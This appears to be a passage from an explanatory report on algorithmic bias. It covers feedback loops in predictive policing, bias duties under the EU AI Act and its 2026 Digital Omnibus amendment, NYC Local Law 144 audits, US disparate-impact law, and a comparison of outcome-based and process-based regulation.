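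Take two districts, and suppose that a patrol finds a crime on 60% of its visits to district A and 50% of its visits to district B. In the first month the police divide their patrols equally. After that, they divide each month's patrols in proportion to the crimes that they found the month before. If $p$ is A's share of patrols this month, its share next month will on average be

$$p' = \frac{0.6\,p}{0.6\,p + 0.5\,(1-p)}$$

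This multiplies the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ every month.

| Month | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.5% |
| 3 | 59.0% |
| 6 | 71.3% |
| 11 | 86.1% |
| 21 | 97.5% |

The share in month 2 is correct in that it matches the ratio of six crimes in A to five in B. From month 3 onwards, the police count this difference again, because A produces more records both from having slightly more crime and from having more patrols.

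Testing the predictions against police records would make the problem worse. In month 2 the police expect 54.5% of the crimes they find to be in A, but 59% are, so the model seems to have underestimated A's share of crime. Every entry in the records is true. The error is treating the number of crimes found as a measure of crime without allowing for the number of visits.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the loop doesn't amplify the imbalance in this way, but it doesn't correct it either. A district with 60% of the old records gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, produces 60% of the new records, so past over-policing can persist indefinitely.

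Ensign and colleagues compare accumulated crime records to balls in an urn, with one colour for each of two districts. The police draw a ball to choose which district to patrol, put it back, and add another ball of that colour if the patrol finds a crime. The paper proves that the district with the higher crime rate eventually gets almost all the patrols, however small the difference. Adding crimes reported by residents to the records slows the process but does not stop it.

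Their remedy is to discard some of the records from the district that police visit more. If A gets a share $p$ of patrols, the police keep the record of each crime found there with probability $1-p$, and of each crime found in B with probability $p$. The expected numbers of new records are then $0.6\,p(1-p)$ and $0.5\,p(1-p)$, which are always in the correct ratio of six to five. The example assumes that crime rates stay constant and that patrols don't deter crime, so it shows how a loop can start but doesn't predict what will happen in a particular city. Whether extra patrols harm or help the residents of A also depends on what the officers do there.

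### The EU's duties on data and feedback

Laws on AI bias apply at different points in this chain. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 10 requires these providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against the biases they find. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative.

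These duties require providers to consider their design choices, labelling, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, as well as how many members of each group are in the data. A serious check of those assumptions could have exposed the health-care program's use of cost as a substitute for medical need.

To look for bias, a provider may need to know people's ethnicity, religion or health, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the provision in the original Act that let providers of high-risk systems use such data under strict conditions. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers)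 and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

The preamble gives a reason that fits the Kentucky case, which is that deployers' actions can also cause harmful biases. Article 4a allows the organisations it newly covers to use sensitive data to look for bias, but doesn't require them to look. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so a lender can compare error rates between men and women without this permission, though ordinary data protection law still applies.

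The Act also deals with feedback loops. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. *Article 10* also draws special attention to outputs that influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can shift the distribution of a model's input data away from that of its training data.

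Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn, so it doesn't cover a fixed policing model, even if the model's predictions determine where police collect the records for the next version. If the provider trains a new version on those records, the data duties apply to that version, but by then police may have acted on the old one for years.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers can already use the permission in Article 4a to prepare.

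One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that conforms to an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, which gives providers a clearer way to comply. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments only provided more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

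Deman argues in a student thesis that the Act is a product-safety law that treats bias as a technical fault, and that existing EU law still has to decide whether a decision is discriminatory. Deman also finds a gap in how the Act covers emergent bias, which appears only once people use a system. The Act does address use to some extent, by requiring human oversight and giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But human oversight is not enough to remove bias, as the loan officer in the earlier example shows.

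### Selection rates and business necessity in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires audits of the results produced by automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published results are very unequal.

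A tool can also have equal selection rates but unequal error rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are qualified. The tool selects 40 qualified men, but picks 40 women at random, of whom about 20 are qualified. The ratio of the selection rates is 1.0, but the tool has selected 80% of the qualified men and only about 40% of the qualified women.

The audit also covers only the tool's output, so it would miss recruiters who reject women the tool selects. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so employers can argue that a score was just one factor among many. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective.

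US disparate-impact law concerns the effect of an employer's practice on people. It grew out of Griggs v. Duke Power Co., which involved an unnecessary high-school diploma requirement, and Congress wrote it into the federal employment statute in 1991. A claim has three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular practice, such as screening by a model, disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity.

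The law doesn't require an applicant to prove intent or to find out whether the model's bias came from the data or the learning process. But the employer may support its defence with biased evidence, such as ratings from supervisors who underrate women.

It is also unclear how much disparity a business necessity can justify. Plecko and Bareinboim propose a weak and a strong version of business necessity. In their hiring example, the effect that ran through doctorates accounted for a gap of 5 points in past hiring and 10 points after the threshold. Weak necessity would let the company reproduce the original 5 points but not let the threshold add more, while strong necessity would allow all 10. These categories are a technical proposal for regulators, and US courts do not use them.

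In April 2025, the president issued an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. The order could not repeal the employment statute, so job applicants can still sue under it.

Mobley v. Workday tests who can be liable. Derek Mobley says more than 100 employers rejected him through Workday's hiring software, and alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case illustrates Stinson's point that locating a bias doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Even if the bias were in Workday's model, a court would still have to decide how much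 responsibility Workday, the employers or both bear for the rejections.

### What each rule can miss

Voluntary guidance covers more of the stages at which bias can arise than most laws do. A 2022 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Special Publication 1270, covers systemic bias in institutions, statistical and computational bias, and human bias, including bias in how people use a system. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report from two international standards bodies, describes sources of bias and ways to measure it throughout a system's life. Following this guidance does not by itself protect a company from a discrimination claim.

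Where an auditor looks for bias can determine whether they find it. The earlier lender had accurate records, but it used one slope for two groups of equal size, and its errors were twice as large for group B. A hiring tool can pass its tests while the recruiters who use it override it mainly to reject women.

| Rule | Main point of inspection | Accurate data, biased model | Passing model, harmful use |
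|---|---|---|---|
| EU *Article 10* | Training, validation and testing data | Can miss it | Misses it |
| EU Article 15, on feedback | Systems that continue to learn | Covers it only if there is a loop | Covers it only if there is a loop |
| Local Law 144 | The tool's selection or scoring rates | Detects gaps in rates, but not in errors | Misses it |
| US disparate-impact law | The effect of an employer's practice | Covers it if it excludes a group | Covers it if the applicant can show the effect |
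| NIST and ISO/IEC documents | The whole life cycle | Advise testing for it | Advise considering it |

The table treats each rule separately, which is somewhat unfair to the EU. The Act's duties on risk management and accuracy could lead a provider to find the lender's error even if checking its data did not. Similarly, if the recruiters deliberately reject women because of their sex, ordinary discrimination law applies, whether or not they used a model.

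### Should the law regulate outcomes or process?

An advantage of outcome rules is that a court can ask whether an employer's practice excluded a group without first working out how much of the disparity came from the data and how much from learning, a question that often has no single correct answer. Outcome rules also cover the decisions people make using a model's recommendations. In the earlier Kentucky figures, the gap was 3.3 points in the recommendations and 9.3 points in the bail decisions. Companies can also choose how to reduce a disparity, which matters when the best method varies from case to case.

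But a liability rule usually applies only after people have been harmed, and only if they know enough to complain. The Dutch parents could not exercise their legal rights because the system was too opaque for them to understand the decisions about them. When there are only a handful of hiring decisions, a gap between groups could also easily be due to chance. An outcome rule needs a standard too, and fairness conditions still conflict after a legislature has chosen one. If it chooses equal selection rates, an employer can comply by selecting candidates from one group more carelessly.

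Process rules can prevent harm. Questioning a target variable before training is cheaper than compensating patients years later, and a developer can check for demeaning output even when the model makes no decisions that could be counted. But a company can document its data thoroughly and still release a biased model. The law must also specify which checks are adequate while researchers still disagree about them, and the EU's missing standards show how long that can take. Raposo's objection to the burden has some merit here, because a company pays for the checks whether or not its model would have harmed anyone.

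Colorado tried to combine the approaches in its 2024 AI law. As first passed, the law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined partly by unequal effects. Deployers also had to carry out impact assessments. In August 2025, after failing to agree on changes, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The original text doesn't show whether combining a duty about process with a definition based partly on outcomes works in practice.

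The two kinds of rule can support each other if the process duties produce the evidence that outcome rules need. For a court or an employer, the most useful record may simply list the model's recommendation, the final decision and the person's group for every case, kept under safeguards like those in Article 4a. An investigator could then calculate how large the disparity would have been if decision-makers had always followed the model, and how much their departures from it increased or reduced the disparity.
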